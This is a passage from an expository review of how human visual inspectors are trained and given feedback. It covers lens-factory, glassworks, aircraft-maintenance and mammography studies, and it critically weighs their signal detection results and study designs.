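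He compared five kinds of help: feedback alone, cueing alone, cueing and feedback on alternate slides, the same mixture with a summary of results after each block, and feedback with the points score after each block. Half the students had help on every training slide, and the other half had help that tapered off. Half trained at a steady defect rate and half at a varying one.

In the tests with a steady defect rate, no kind of help made a clear difference, and sensitivity fell slightly after training. Embrey found this hard to explain but suggested that the students may have missed having the lights that guided them in the two previous sessions. In the tests with a varying rate, sensitivity rose slightly, and it rose most for students who had trained at a steady defect rate with help that was gradually withdrawn. Training with a mixture of cues, feedback and summaries, also at a steady rate,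 moved the criterion furthest towards the ideal, reducing both false alarms and detections.

These results are fragile. Embrey tested 20 combinations of five kinds of help, two schedules and two defect-rate conditions, with one student for each. Only five students had both fading help and a steady rate, and each had a different kind of help. Only one of his measures of sensitivity gave a significant result for fading. The experiment had no untrained group, so practice could explain the overall rise. For the steady-rate sessions, he ran 360 significance tests on separate blocks of slides. About 18 of these would look significant by chance, and he doubted those results himself.

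In the third razor-blade experiment, trainees given only fading help did no better than trainees who had "cognitive pre-training", a preparatory phase, before the same help. The experimenter concluded that preparation was useful. The result is weak evidence for that, but a short briefing takes little time. The FAA researchers recommend an overview before practice, so that trainees can fit the details into a general picture.

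The FAA researchers cite Drury and Kleiner's advice to start with rapid, frequent feedback and reduce it until it matches what the inspector will get at work. Embrey thought the right time to cut back depends on the task. It is sensible to include a short block without help in every session, because a sharp drop in scores during that block shows that the trainee still depends on the help.

### Order and active practice

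In progressive-part training, instructors divide a complicated inspection task into parts. The trainee practises the first part up to a set standard, then the first and second together, and so on. According to the FAA researchers, Drury reported good results with this method on industrial inspection tasks. When parts depend heavily on one another, trainees may struggle to put them back together, so it can be better to practise the whole task from the start. In inspection, naming types of defect and judging their severity are quite easy to separate, but searching an item and deciding when to stop searching are not.

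Trainees also learn more if they have to respond at every stage. *Training programs for inspection* (Czaja and Drury, 1981) compared two programmes for a complex visual inspection task, using 42 people in three age groups. The programmes differed only in whether trainees had to respond actively at each step. People on the active programme made fewer errors, and the drop was in the kinds of error the programme targeted, so a general boost in effort or attention is a less likely explanation. Older trainees made more errors than younger ones, but the gap between age groups was smaller than the gap between programmes. A manager with an older team therefore gains more from changing a passive course of slides and lectures into an active one than from recruiting younger trainees.

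Adaptive training changes the programme according to the trainee's results. In a post-office study cited by FAA researchers, operators trained this way learned to sort mail at 1.8 seconds or less per item with an error rate below 1 per cent. A simple version for inspectors is to give each person more examples of the defects they miss most often.

### What experienced lens inspectors did differently

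A factory that made plastic lenses for glasses built its training from a comparison of its experts and newcomers. Most defects were a few tenths of a millimetre across, and inspectors had about five seconds per lens. A lens with a defect could still be acceptable, depending on the defect's type, size and distance from the centre, and on how many others there were. Trainees had learned on the job how to hold and dust a lens, but nobody had taught them how to search it or judge how serious a defect was. Experienced inspectors said they did not search at all because defects stuck out "a mile". Many errors persisted after weeks of training.

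*Quality control in the optical industry* tested nine inspection supervisors with more than 15 years' experience and nine operators with less than one. They all judged the same 50 lenses twice, about a week apart. Twenty lenses had no defect, 10 had an acceptable defect, 10 had one just beyond the limit, and 10 had one well beyond it. In the first test, they only had to say whether each lens had a defect. In the second, they had to decide whether it was acceptable.

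| Type of lens | Errors in saying whether there was a defect: experts / novices | Errors in deciding whether the lens was acceptable: experts / novices |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | 11% / 18% | 2% / 4% |
| Acceptable defect | 48% / 30% | 10% / 17% |
| Just beyond the limit | 16% / 6% | 43% / 31% |
| Well beyond the limit | 6% / 3% | 21% / 8% |

The experts were faster, averaging 6.4 seconds per lens against 9.0 for the novices. The researchers estimated decision time by subtracting the times in the first test from those in the second. The difference was largest on lenses just beyond the limit, where novices took about 4.5 seconds longer to decide. But the experts were less accurate overall, misjudging 19 per cent of lenses against 15 per cent for the novices. They rejected fewer good lenses but accepted more bad ones.

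The researchers concluded from a signal detection analysis that the experts were also better at telling lenses apart, with d′ values in the second test of 10.65 for experts and 8.29 for novices. Those values can't be on the usual scale, where an inspector who detects 99 per cent of defects with 1 per cent false alarms has a d′ of 4.65. Calculated in the usual way from the average error rates, d′ is about 2.0 for both groups in the first test and 2.2 for both in the second. The criterion in the second test is about 0.6 for experts and 0.3 for novices. Fifteen years of experience had apparently made the experts quicker and more willing to accept lenses, but no more sensitive to defects. However, the test had no time limit, and novices might have done worse at the factory's normal speed.

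Training newcomers to copy the experts may also teach them to accept bad lenses. A classified set of lenses avoids this if its answers come from the standard and not from the habits of senior staff.

### The programme for new lens inspectors

The researchers decided that newcomers needed to remember each type of defect clearly and to know how severe a defect had to be before they should reject the lens. They tested a way of teaching each of these before combining them.

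In the first trial, 30 recruits with no inspection experience learned five types of defect from ten typical examples, then identified the defects on 20 other lenses, some similar to the typical examples and some very different. Half the recruits got the answer after each lens, and the other half got the answers at the end of each round. Immediate answers worked better in the first of four rounds, but the group with delayed answers then caught up, which supports phasing out help quickly. Accuracy passed 85 per cent within a 45-minute session. However, the recruits seem to have judged the same 20 lenses in every round, so part of the gain may have come from remembering particular lenses.

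In the second trial, another 30 recruits learned to sort lens defects into four grades of severity. Half compared each defect with a printed scale, while the other half saw the scale once and then judged from memory. Both groups got the correct answer immediately after each lens. On 20 lenses they had not practised on, the memory group graded 70 per cent correctly and the scale group 65 per cent, a difference that was not significant overall. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. The memory group did better immediately after training, but not two days later. Both groups graded the mildest and most severe defects more accurately than those in between.

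The full programme lasted 12 months and trained 15 employees who were new to inspection. After 20 hours of basic instruction, they alternated between training and production. They practised on ten increasingly difficult sets of 28 lenses. The early sets grouped defects by type and marked them, while the later sets mixed the types without marking them. Trainees got immediate feedback throughout and could repeat a set until they judged more than 90 per cent of it correctly.

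The researchers tested the trainees four times on new lenses, without feedback, and compared them with seven experts. By the last test, after six months of alternating work and training, the trainees recognised good lenses as well as the experts did, but still found fewer defects and rejected fewer bad lenses. Most of the improvement in rejecting bad lenses came between the first and second tests. After 12 months, the average error rate in random checks on the production lines was 2.19 per cent for the trainees and 1.69 per cent for the experts.

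This test is more convincing than most because it used new lenses and real production checks. But it had no comparison group, so a year of ordinary on-the-job training might have produced much of the improvement. The trainees were also volunteers, and the degrees of freedom in several of the analyses suggest that only nine of the 15 had complete results. The programme combined cues, feedback, easy-to-hard ordering and grouping by type, so the results can't show which of them mattered. They do show that newcomers can come close to experts within a year.

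### Simulators and factory programmes

Aircraft inspectors can't easily practise on real cracks, so Gramopadhye, Drury and Prabhu turned to simulators. *Training strategies for visual inspection* (1997) reviews a series of their simulator experiments and advises on how to apply the conclusions to training programmes. Some of this work concerns process feedback, which can tell trainees how far apart the points where their eyes stopped were and which areas they missed. According to the FAA researchers, experiments support its benefit for inspection. That makes sense for search errors, since telling trainees they missed a crack doesn't show them where they failed to look. Training in a fixed search path is a related method, and researchers working on metal castings report in *Training methods for visual inspection tasks* that video instruction in a row-by-row path beat a more basic version.

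Kleiner and Drury's *Design and evaluation of an inspection training programme* describes a programme based on a task analysis at a factory that made precision metal components. After training, both individual inspectors' results and plant-wide statistics improved. The plant-wide figures are valuable because a trainee can do well on a practice set and then return to old habits on the line. They are also harder to interpret, since a new supplier or a better machine can change them too. Comparison with a second line or plant that starts training later would help to separate the effect of training from these other changes.

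### A randomised trial with mammogram readers

The strongest trial design comes from medicine. In *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014) tested 119 American radiologists on 109 breast X-rays, then randomly assigned them to self-paced training on a DVD, a one-day seminar with two experts, or a control group. Of the 119, 102 finished the trial. The researchers chose 40 teaching cases, 18 of them cancers, to show the kinds of findings that the radiologists had often missed or misread in the first test.

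On the DVD, the radiologist first decided whether the woman needed further tests and clicked on the suspicious spot. The program then showed whether the answer was right, displayed the images again with any important finding marked, and explained the reasoning. At the seminar, participants worked through the same cases on their own computers, saw how the whole class had answered, and discussed each case with an expert. The final test used 110 X-rays, none from the teaching set, and most participants took it three to nine months after their training. Everyone, including the control group, received a report comparing their first test results with those of experts and peers, so the trial measured the added benefit of the teaching cases beyond that report.

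The researchers scored answers against two standards: whether the woman had cancer, and whether three experts agreed that she needed further tests. Against the experts' standard, the DVD group's odds of finding an abnormality rose by a factor 1.34 times as large as the control group's. A reader who would otherwise find 70 per cent of abnormalities would find about 76 per cent. The X-rays that the DVD group flagged were also more likely to need further tests, and the group did not raise significantly more false alarms. Against the cancer standard, the DVD group's detection rate did not improve significantly.

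The seminar did worse, as its participants were less likely than the control group to clear healthy women, with odds about 0.8 times as high. If the control group correctly cleared 90 per cent of healthy women, the seminar group would have cleared about 88 per cent, giving 12 false alarms per hundred healthy women instead of 10. The seminar group's detection rate was not significantly better than the control group's, so its members seem mostly to have become a little readier to call women back.

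There are reasons to be cautious about both results. Detection against the experts' standard also rose by about 7 per cent in the control group, which shows how much retesting or the feedback report can do without any teaching. The researchers made 16 comparisons (two kinds of training, four measures and two standards), and most of the significant results only just passed the usual threshold. The clearest was the DVD group's improvement in the share of flagged X-rays that were correctly flagged (p = 0.004). The proportion of participants who improved at all did not differ significantly between groups. Radiologists who could not travel to the seminar were randomly reassigned to the other two groups, which made the seminar group smaller and possibly different. In the DVD group, 23 participants also did extra practice on at least one of 21 optional cases.

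Other trials support this. Health Imaging's *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms* describes a review in which detection on test sets rose in every study that measured it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly clear, improved in 75 per cent. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to say which kind of training works best. These counts do not show how large the gains were, and small studies that found no benefit may not have been published.

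### When a trainee improves only on the training set

In the severity trial, the full lens programme and the mammography trial, researchers tested people on items they had not practised on. Embrey's final test on steady defect rates repeated the first, with the same single type of defect, and the key test in the razor-blade work was whether performance held up without help. None of these trials held back a whole type of defect to see whether training on some types helps with others, so an instructor should assume that each important type needs its own examples.

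Memory of the items can inflate practice scores, especially when trainees repeat a set until they pass, as they could in the lens factory. Each new attempt should therefore use a fresh set of similar difficulty. Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. The factory required at least 26 correct answers out of 28. A trainee whose true accuracy is only 80 per cent would reach that on about 6 per cent of attempts, and at least once in five attempts about 27 per cent of the time, even with no memory of the lenses.

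To find out what has gone wrong, the instructor can mix familiar and new items in one session without any help and compare the scores:

- If the trainee does badly on both, the skill probably depends on the cues or answers. More practice with help that fades slowly is the remedy.
- If the trainee does well on familiar items and badly on new ones, the examples were too few or too alike. The lens researchers found that accuracy depended strongly on how closely a defect resembled the typical example, so the new practice items should include unusual versions as well as textbook ones. The instructor should also look for accidental clues, such as a scratch or a handwritten number on every defective sample.
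- If the trainee detects more defects among the new items than before training but also rejects more good ones, the criterion has probably moved. More good items in the practice set, with feedback on every false alarm, should help.
- If the trainee misses only one type of defect, that type needs separate practice.

Luck strongly affects scores on a single short test, so comparing scores on familiar and new items is more reliable over several sessions or across a whole group of trainees. New items can come from the production line if someone saves confirmed defects and good items that inspectors wrongly rejected, and adds them to the collection each month.

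## Giving inspectors feedback on their regular work

After training, inspectors rarely learn whether their verdicts were right. According to the FAA's *Phase II Progress Report* (1993), airlines had no regular system for telling them. Inspectors could ask a supervisor or colleague about a borderline case but rarely did. The mechanic who repairs a reported defect and the "buy-back" inspector who checks the repair both find out how bad it was, but neither usually tells the person who found it. Airlines also postpone many repairs. They fix the most serious class of defect at once, fix or defer the middle class depending on workload, and generally leave the least serious until the next inspection.

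Inspectors hear even less about the defects they miss. Only an audit or a quality-control check would reveal a miss, and these checks did not reach every inspector regularly. The FAA researchers thought that re-inspecting enough work to report misses routinely would cost too much, and suggested periodic retraining or practice with feedback away from the job. According to *Noise, feedback training, and visual inspection performance*, the gains from such practice may not carry over to the factory, because a training room often lacks the noise and other conditions of the real work. Feedback on regular work avoids that problem, but someone has to know which items are actually defective.

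### Where the right answers come from

A line inspector sorts items into an accepted pile and a rejected pile, and both contain errors. The rejected pile is easy to check because it is small and someone usually has to repair or scrap the items anyway. The accepted items have already moved down the line. An inspector who gets feedback only on rejected items will therefore hear about every false alarm and no misses, and will naturally respond by rejecting fewer items.

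The best remedy is for a second person to re-inspect a random sample from each pile. Drury and Addison did the calculations for this in *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973), a study of glass inspectors, and Embrey reproduces their formulas. Let a be the share of all items that the inspector accepts, x the share of rejected items that are really good, and y the share of accepted items that are really defective. Then

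detection rate = (1 − x)(1 − a) ÷ [(1 − x)(1 − a) + ya], and

false alarm rate = x(1 − a) ÷ [x(1 − a) + (1 − y)a].

The bottom line of the first formula is also the defect rate in the incoming work, which a factory seldom knows otherwise.

Suppose an inspector handles 10,000 items in a month and accepts 9,000. The re-inspector finds that 30 per cent of a sample of rejects are good, and that 4 of 200 accepted items, or 2 per cent, are defective. The inspector therefore caught an estimated 700 defects and missed 180, a detection rate of 80 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent. The detection rate is very uncertain because it depends on only four defective items. The true share of defects among accepted items could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 per cent, so the detection rate could be between about 61 and 94 per cent. A sample of 2,000 accepted items with 40 defects would narrow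 the range to between 74 and 84 per cent. Re-inspectors should therefore spend most of their time on accepted items, even though they will find few defects there.

Re-inspectors also make mistakes, and the defects left in the accepted pile tend to be hard to find because the inspector has already removed the easy ones. If the re-inspector in this example overlooks one defect in five, the inspector actually missed 225 and the detection rate is 76 per cent. A re-inspector who knows which pile an item came from may also be inclined to agree with the inspector, so it is better to mix the samples.

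Customer returns and later failures cost less to collect, but they are worse evidence. Customers don't notice every defect, and many who do won't return the item. If they return one in ten of the 180 missed items, the apparent detection rate will be 97 per cent. The returned items will mostly have obvious or annoying defects. Failures in service also reveal mainly the defects that cause trouble, and they may come years later, when nobody can tell whether a crack was there at the inspection or grew afterwards. Both sources show only misses, so an inspector who relies on them has a reason to reject more.

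### Faster feedback in a glassworks

In Drury and Addison's study, inspectors on a glassworks line inspected every colour television tube and accepted or rejected it. Special examiners re-inspected samples of the accepted and rejected tubes. After twelve weeks, the examiners moved to a point just after the inspectors on the line, and the inspectors got the examiners' results much sooner. The study therefore compared slow and fast feedback on the same kind of check. The abstract gives its length as ten months, but Embrey counts 12 weeks of data up to the change and 11 after it, or only about five months.

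The share of faults that the inspectors missed fell by half. Detection would therefore rise by 20 percentage points for inspectors who had been missing 40 per cent of faults, and by 5 points for those who had been missing 10 per cent. Sensitivity also rose significantly, meaning that the inspectors caught more faults for any given rate of false alarms. To measure it, Drury and Addison converted each week's detection and false alarm rates to z-scores and plotted one against the other. If signal detection theory fits and the evidence has the same spread for good and faulty items, weeks with the same sensitivity but different criteria should fall along a straight line with a slope of one. The weeks before the change fell roughly along one such line and the weeks after it along another, with a correlation of about 0.8 for each.

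The glass inspectors' criterion also changed. In the weeks with fast feedback, but not before, they demanded more evidence when faults were rarer, in proportion to the ratio of good tubes to faulty ones. Training had moved Embrey's students towards the same ideal policy. Embrey suggests that the inspectors may have gained a better idea of how common faults were, or that the examiners may have given them a steadier idea of how serious each kind of error was.

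Drury and Addison had a third explanation, that the inspectors were trying to keep the share of faulty tubes leaving the line constant. The figures suggested this, because the detection rate fell whenever the incoming glass improved. Managers judged the inspectors partly on that outgoing share. Suppose 1 in every 100 tubes shipped is allowed to be faulty. If 10 per cent of incoming tubes are faulty, the inspectors must catch about 91 per cent of the faults. If 5 per cent are faulty, they need to catch only about 81 per cent, and if 2 per cent are faulty, about half. A factory that gives its inspectors only the outgoing figure therefore encourages them to catch a smaller share of faults as production improves.

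### What a comparison without a control group can show

This evidence is unusually good for a factory study because it comes from many weeks of real work and separates sensitivity from criterion. The inspectors can't have halved their misses just by rejecting more tubes, because they moved to a higher line, and rejecting more tubes would only have moved them along the old one.

But there was no comparison line without the change, so something else could have produced the gain. The faults might have become easier to see, a weak inspector might have left, or customers might have changed their requirements. The weekly record helps test some of these explanations. A sudden jump in week thirteen would suggest that the examiners' move caused the gain, whereas a slow rise from week five would not.

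A bigger difficulty is that the feedback may also have changed the measure of accuracy. The examiners' verdicts defined which tubes were faulty, and Embrey thought that the examiners were probably under the same pressures as the inspectors, such as changing customer requirements. Once they worked side by side, the two groups may have come to agree more. The feedback was meant to teach inspectors the examiners' standard, but if the examiners also drifted towards the inspectors' view, the recorded number of missed faults would fall without any improvement in the glass. Customer complaints are flawed evidence, but they would have been a useful check because they did not depend on the examiners.

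Pooling the inspectors' results creates another problem. Embrey noted that group figures hide differences between individuals, and those differences can distort d′. Suppose two inspectors both have a d′ of 2.5, but the strict one detects 98 per cent of faults and rejects 31 per cent of good tubes, while the lenient one detects 69 per cent and rejects 2 per cent. Their pooled rates give a d′ of only 1.9. If both then adopt a criterion halfway between their old ones, each will detect 89 per cent and reject 11 per cent, and the pooled d′ will rise to 2.5. Pooled misses fall by more than a third, although neither inspector has become any better at telling good glass from bad. These two differ more than most colleagues would, but feedback from a common set of examiners would tend to bring inspectors' standards together. The factory would benefit, but the rise in pooled d′ wouldn't show that feedback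 had taught anyone to see faults.

Embrey describes a later experiment that did have a control group. Zunzanyika and Drury (1975) gave inspectors feedback, advance information about the likely type of defect, or both, on batches in which 10, 20 or 30 per cent of items were defective. The control group inspected the same batches without either. The differences between the kinds of information were no greater than the control group's improvement through practice alone. However, the criterion followed the defect rate in the informed groups but not in the control group. In the glassworks, it had followed the defect rate only after the change.

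Both studies are therefore evidence that feedback helps inspectors match their criterion to the defect rate, but only the uncontrolled one is evidence that it improves sensitivity. Training with immediate answers likewise shifted the criterion of Embrey's students but not their sensitivity. Feedback could also make inspectors more reluctant to report defects, which a manager would not want where defects are dangerous. Szalma (1997) studied vigilance tasks, in which people watch for occasional signals over a long period. After training with feedback, observers answered more cautiously on tasks that required them to compare things with one another, but not on a task that required an absolute judgement.

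### Information or motivation

Even if the faster feedback caused the improvement in the glassworks, it could have done so in different ways. The inspectors might have learned what they had been missing. Embrey could not see why their sensitivity (d′) should have risen unless the examiners had given them some insight into the critical defects. But the examiners now also worked next to the inspectors and would quickly notice a careless mistake, so the inspectors may have looked harder. That would raise d′ too, because d′ reflects search as well as decision.

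A trial with three shifts could separate the effect of feedback from that of supervision. On the first shift, inspectors would know that examiners were checking their work nearby but would get no results until the end of the month. On the second, they would get their scores every day. On the third, they would get daily scores and also handle the tubes they had missed. If the third shift did no better than the first, supervision would be the likelier cause of any gain, and the manager could skip collecting the missed tubes. The result would also help predict how long the gain will last, since an effect that depends on the examiners' presence should disappear soon after they leave.

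### Telling inspectors how they searched

The glass inspectors got outcome feedback, and process feedback seems a sensible addition for inspectors who miss defects because of search errors. Gramopadhye, Drury and Sharit (1997), in *Feedback strategies for visual search in airframe structural inspection*, compared the two on a computer simulation of aircraft inspection. Outcome feedback improved performance most, and process feedback made the search more efficient. People who saw a picture of their search path and the area they had covered also searched better.

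The FAA's *Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (1993) has a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, and the details make the result less encouraging. The participants were 24 engineering students in four groups of six. They moved a small lit window, like a flashlight beam, over pictures of a fuselage and clicked on cracked rivets, loose rivets, dents and corrosion. Each area contained no more than two faults. After a first test on 15 areas, they practised on three sets of 25 areas and then took a second test on 15 areas without feedback.

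During practice, one group got scores for speed and accuracy after each set. Another got figures describing its search, such as the share of the area covered and how much the stops overlapped. A third saw its search path on the screen as it worked, and the control group got no feedback. The table gives the percentage change between the two tests.

| Measure | No feedback | Speed and accuracy scores | Search figures | Picture of search path |
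|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stops | +6.6 | −27.8 | −54.1 | −30.9 |
| Area covered | +2.1 | −0.9 | −7.0 | +1.9 |
| Time to find a fault | 0 | −37.1 | −26.0 | −15.2 |
| Time before giving up on an area | −4.9 | −51.1 | −50.4 | −35.4 |
| Faults detected | −1.2 | −1.0 | −8.1 | +1.6 |

Students who received feedback became much faster, but no group clearly detected more faults. Practice without feedback had almost no effect. The "greatest improvement in performance" from outcome feedback was in speed, which helps a factory with a backlog but doesn't make aircraft passengers safer if inspectors still miss cracks.

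The group that received search figures did worst. Its members made half as many stops, with much less overlap, but they covered less of the fuselage and found 8 per cent fewer faults. The FAA researchers concluded that people improve whatever the feedback measures. People can reduce overlap by looking at less, so a team that uses search figures should put coverage first and not praise anyone for speed until coverage is complete. The picture of the search path seems safer, since students who saw it saved time without covering less. But with six students per group, the differences in detection could easily be due to chance, and students at a screen may not behave like inspectors with years of habits.

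Process feedback is also harder to give on regular work than in a simulator. A simulator can record which part of an image was on the screen, but no one in a hangar records where each inspector pointed the flashlight. A supervisor can watch part of an inspection and point out any skipped areas, which may be the most that a small team can manage.

### The larger body of evidence in medicine

Researchers have tested feedback at work far more often on doctors than on inspectors. In "audit and feedback", someone measures a clinician's practice over a period, compares it with a standard or with colleagues' practice, and tells the clinician the result. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has reviewed this work several times, most recently in *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025).

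*Audit and feedback* covers 292 trials. In 81 per cent of them the feedback went to physicians, and the most common subject was prescribing, followed by ordering tests. The paper's central comparison uses 177 trials that tested feedback against a control and measured how often clinicians did the right thing. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6 points, so in about a quarter of them feedback did nothing or made practice worse. A weighted average was higher, at 6.2 points, with a plausible range from 4.1 to 8.2.

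The glassworks result was large by that standard. If the inspectors had been missing more than about 17 per cent of faults, halving the misses raised detection by more than 8.6 percentage points, which would be in the top quarter of the medical results. A team should plan for a smaller gain. If its inspectors find 70 per cent of defects, the medical figures suggest that feedback would typically raise this to 73 per cent, and that 76 would be a good result. Reliably detecting a rise from 70 to 73 per cent takes thousands of checked defects.

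The gains in medical trials have also shrunk from one review to the next. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* gives a median of 7 points for the 47 trials with comparable measures in the 2003 review. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports a median of 4.3 points for a later Cochrane review of 140 trials. Larger and better trials often produce smaller effects, and the control groups' care may have improved, but these explanations are guesses. The trials rarely tested feedback by itself. More than half of the intervention groups also got education, and 39 per cent of the trials had a high risk of bias.

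The medical trials are better evidence about motivation and habit than about perception, because a doctor who orders an unnecessary test usually knows the guideline and feedback is a reminder to follow it. An inspector who misses a crack may never have seen it, and a score will not make it visible. The trials therefore probably apply best to errors such as skipped areas, hurried searches and a poorly set threshold for calling something a defect, and least to defects that the inspector cannot recognise.

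### Choices to make

A manager first has to decide how soon inspectors should get their results. The glassworks study supports giving results quickly, and quick results also mean the item may still be there to look at. An inspector who picks up the missed tube can find the fault and see why it was easy to overlook, but learns very little from a percentage at the end of the month. Feedback is too slow if inspectors keep missing the same kind of defect month after month, or dispute their results because nobody can produce the item. If feedback is too fast, inspectors may come to depend on the examiners and detect fewer defects on days when the examiners are absent. A manager can measure this only by checking those days' work later.

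Feedback works better when it gives people their own figures rather than their team's, and when it uses measures with plenty of room for improvement, according to a summary from OHRI, the Ottawa hospital research institute where several of the Cochrane reviewers have worked. These conclusions come from exploratory comparisons between trials, so they are weaker than the main result. In inspection, individual scores are unreliable when they rest on few defects. If two inspectors have true detection rates of 75 and 85 per cent and each score rests on ten defects a week, the weaker inspector will do as well as or better than the stronger one in about two weeks out of five. With 100 defects behind each score, this happens about one time in twenty. A ranking that reshuffles every week is a sign that the scores are mostly luck. The manager can then show individuals the items they missed straight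 away and hold back their percentages until enough defects have accumulated. A steady group average can also hide one inspector who misses half the defects.

Inspectors should also hear about both misses and false alarms. If they hear only about misses, they will tend to reject more, so detection will rise but more good items will end up in the reject pile. If they hear only about false alarms, as happens when repairers are the only source of feedback, the reject pile will contain fewer good items but customer complaints will increase. Reporting the incoming defect rate also helps, because inspectors need it to set their criterion. A detection rate that falls whenever production improves suggests that inspectors are aiming at a fixed level of outgoing quality.

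Finally, the manager must decide who sees the scores. In the Cochrane review of 140 trials, feedback had larger effects when it came from a supervisor or colleague, more than once, in speech and in writing, and with a clear target and an action plan. The OHRI summary adds that involving respected colleagues and comparing people with top performers also helps. Public league tables and links to pay are unnecessary for any of this, and they give inspectors a reason to argue with the examiners or choose easy work. An examiner who sits beside the inspectors all day may find it hard to keep marking them down. If the examiners' figures improve month after month while returns and later failures stay the same, the manager should have someone from outside the group re-inspect a sample without knowing the inspector's or the examiner's verdict.

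## Telling inspectors in advance what to look for and where

Feedforward is information that inspectors get before they start, whereas feedback comes after they have judged an item. Embrey gives two examples. Film inspectors at Ilford received a card with the manufacturing history of each batch, and furnace operators in the glass industry warned the inspectors further down the line that the number of defects might change. Giving inspectors this information costs very little compared with training or re-inspection, but an inspector who relies on wrong information may do worse than one who has none.

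Feedforward comes in four kinds, which affect different parts of the job:

| What inspectors learn in advance | Example | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| How common defects are | "About 2 items in 100 will be defective" | Criterion |
| Which types to expect | "Look for scratches from the new conveyor" | What they search for, and which standard they apply |
| How to move their eyes | "Work in rows from the top left corner" | Search |
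| Where defects tend to lie | A drawing of the part with two zones marked | Search, and the criterion inside the marked zones |

Marking a zone also affects the criterion, because an inspector who expects defects there needs less evidence to call something a defect. Some of the extra defects found in a marked zone may therefore come with extra false alarms.

### How common defects are

An inspector who knows that defects are rare should want more evidence before rejecting an item. Suppose that an inspector with a d′ of 2 examines 1,000 items, 100 of them defective, and that missing a defect is as bad as rejecting a good item. With the criterion that would be ideal if half the items were defective, the inspector catches 84 defects and rejects 143 good items. The ideal criterion for a 10 per cent defect rate is much stricter. With it, the inspector catches 46 defects and rejects 16 good items.

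Total errors fall from 159 to 70, but misses rise from 16 to 54. A manager who tells inspectors that defects are rare should therefore expect more misses, which is a bad result where defects are dangerous. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the ideal criterion at a 10 per cent defect rate is the same as at a 50 per cent rate with equal costs, so the inspector should not require more evidence before rejecting an item. Inspectors therefore need to know the cost of each type of error as well as the defect rate.

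Embrey tested how well people use this kind of information. Three students watched a screen on which a spot of light, standing in for a defect, sometimes appeared for a quarter of a second. He made the spot so dim that each student could only just see it. The students answered with the same six buttons used in his training experiments. Each had already done at least 2,000 practice trials, half of them with a spot.

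In Embrey's fourth experiment, the defect rate was either 50 or 10 per cent throughout each session of 500 trials. Before each session, he told the students either that the rate would be the same as during practice or that it would be "low". In half of the sessions, they also saw a summary of their detections, misses, false alarms and points after every 100 trials. He measured their criterion as β, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be for a defective item than for a good one before the student rejects it. The table gives the logarithm of β, so a higher figure means that the student needed stronger evidence to reject an item.

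| Defect rate | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.87 |

The students were stricter when defects were rare, but the difference was statistically significant only with feedback. If these are natural logarithms, the ideal values were 0 and about 2.2, so even with feedback the students moved only a little over halfway. Embrey thought that students without feedback did not know how far to adjust because they knew defects would be rarer but not by how much. That is a reason to give inspectors a figure instead of a word like "low", although he did not test giving an exact figure here. With three students, the experiment may also have been too small to confirm a real but smaller shift without feedback. Sensitivity did not change in any condition.

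In the fifth experiment, the defect rate fell from 50 to 20 per cent after the first 200 trials of a session. When the students were warned that the rate would change at some point, they adopted a stricter criterion, with or without feedback. Without a warning, they kept roughly the same one, even though they saw their results after every 100 trials.

Warned students without feedback kept getting stricter about what they called a defect until the end of the session, while those with feedback levelled off. Embrey suggested that a strict inspector finds fewer defects, underestimates how common they are, and so becomes stricter still. This could happen in any factory where inspectors estimate the defect rate from their own rejects, and occasionally telling them the rate found by re-inspection would stop it.

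The experiment probably exaggerates the value of the warning. All three students did the session without a warning first, and afterwards Embrey told any who had missed the fall in the defect rate about it. They may therefore have been expecting another fall in the session with a warning.

Telling inspectors the defect rate in advance also matters less when defects are easy to see. Embrey describes a 1972 study by Sims, in which people inspected printed pictures of circuit boards and guessed before each one whether it would be defective. Defect rates were 26, 14 or 2 per cent. Within 30 boards, people's guesses differed between the three rates, and those who knew the rate in advance guessed no more accurately than those who did not. Their guesses followed the share of boards they had classified as defective. Embrey concluded that people rely on outside information when the task gives them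 unreliable evidence. Knowing the defect rate is therefore most useful to inspectors looking for faint or ambiguous defects, and adds little for those looking for missing components.

### Which types of defect to expect

There is less evidence about telling inspectors which types of defect are likely. Zunzanyika and Drury's experiment found no clear benefit from doing so beyond that of practice. One reason may be that inspectors who already know every type gain little from a reminder.

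Newcomers may gain more, but what they learn can be narrow. In a simulated luggage search, people practised finding knives in cluttered X-ray images over five sessions. All of their improvement came from recognising the knives better. They scanned no more effectively, and they did worse when unfamiliar objects appeared. An inspector who expects scratches may likewise overlook a dent, or a new kind of scratch. The same concern applies to prompts that ask code reviewers to look for security flaws. A warning about defect types should therefore add one or two likely defects to the usual list, not replace it.

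### A fixed path for the eyes

The third kind of feedforward teaches inspectors a path for scanning the item, and gives no information about the defects. Following the path lets them cover the whole item once without having to remember where they have looked.

Hrymak and Codd (2021), in *Improving Visual Inspection Reliability in Aircraft Maintenance*, tested a fixed inspection route with 100 aircraft technicians, 61 of them apprentices. The technicians did pre-flight inspections of a Cessna, a Fouga Magister jet or an Alouette helicopter. Each aircraft had about 35 known defects, some planted by the researchers, such as loose panels, missing rivets and tools left in the engine compartment.

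A control group of 48 inspected the aircraft in their usual way. The other 52 first had a 40-minute lesson, in which they learned to divide the aircraft into areas, inspect the areas in a set order, and scan each one in rows from the top left corner to the bottom. They also carried a sheet listing the order of the areas. The control group found 36 per cent of the defects and the trained group found 56 per cent.

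The trained technicians also took longer, about 49 minutes on average against 26 for the control group. In the simplest model of random search, each extra minute catches the same fraction of the remaining defects. Someone who finds 36 per cent in 26 minutes would then find about 56 per cent in 49 minutes, which is what the trained group achieved. The fixed route may therefore have worked only by making people look for longer. However, the model overestimates what the control group would find with more time, because it treats all defects as equally easy to notice. Inspectors actually find the easy ones first, and fewer in later minutes. A third group, given no lesson but told to spend 49 minutes on the aircraft, would show how much the route itself contributed.

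The trained group repeated the exercise three more times. After each inspection, the researchers told them which general areas of the aircraft contained defects they had missed. Detection rose to 65 per cent, then 70, and was 68 per cent in the last round, which only 18 people could attend because of Covid restrictions. The control group did not repeat the exercise, so practice could explain part of the rise.

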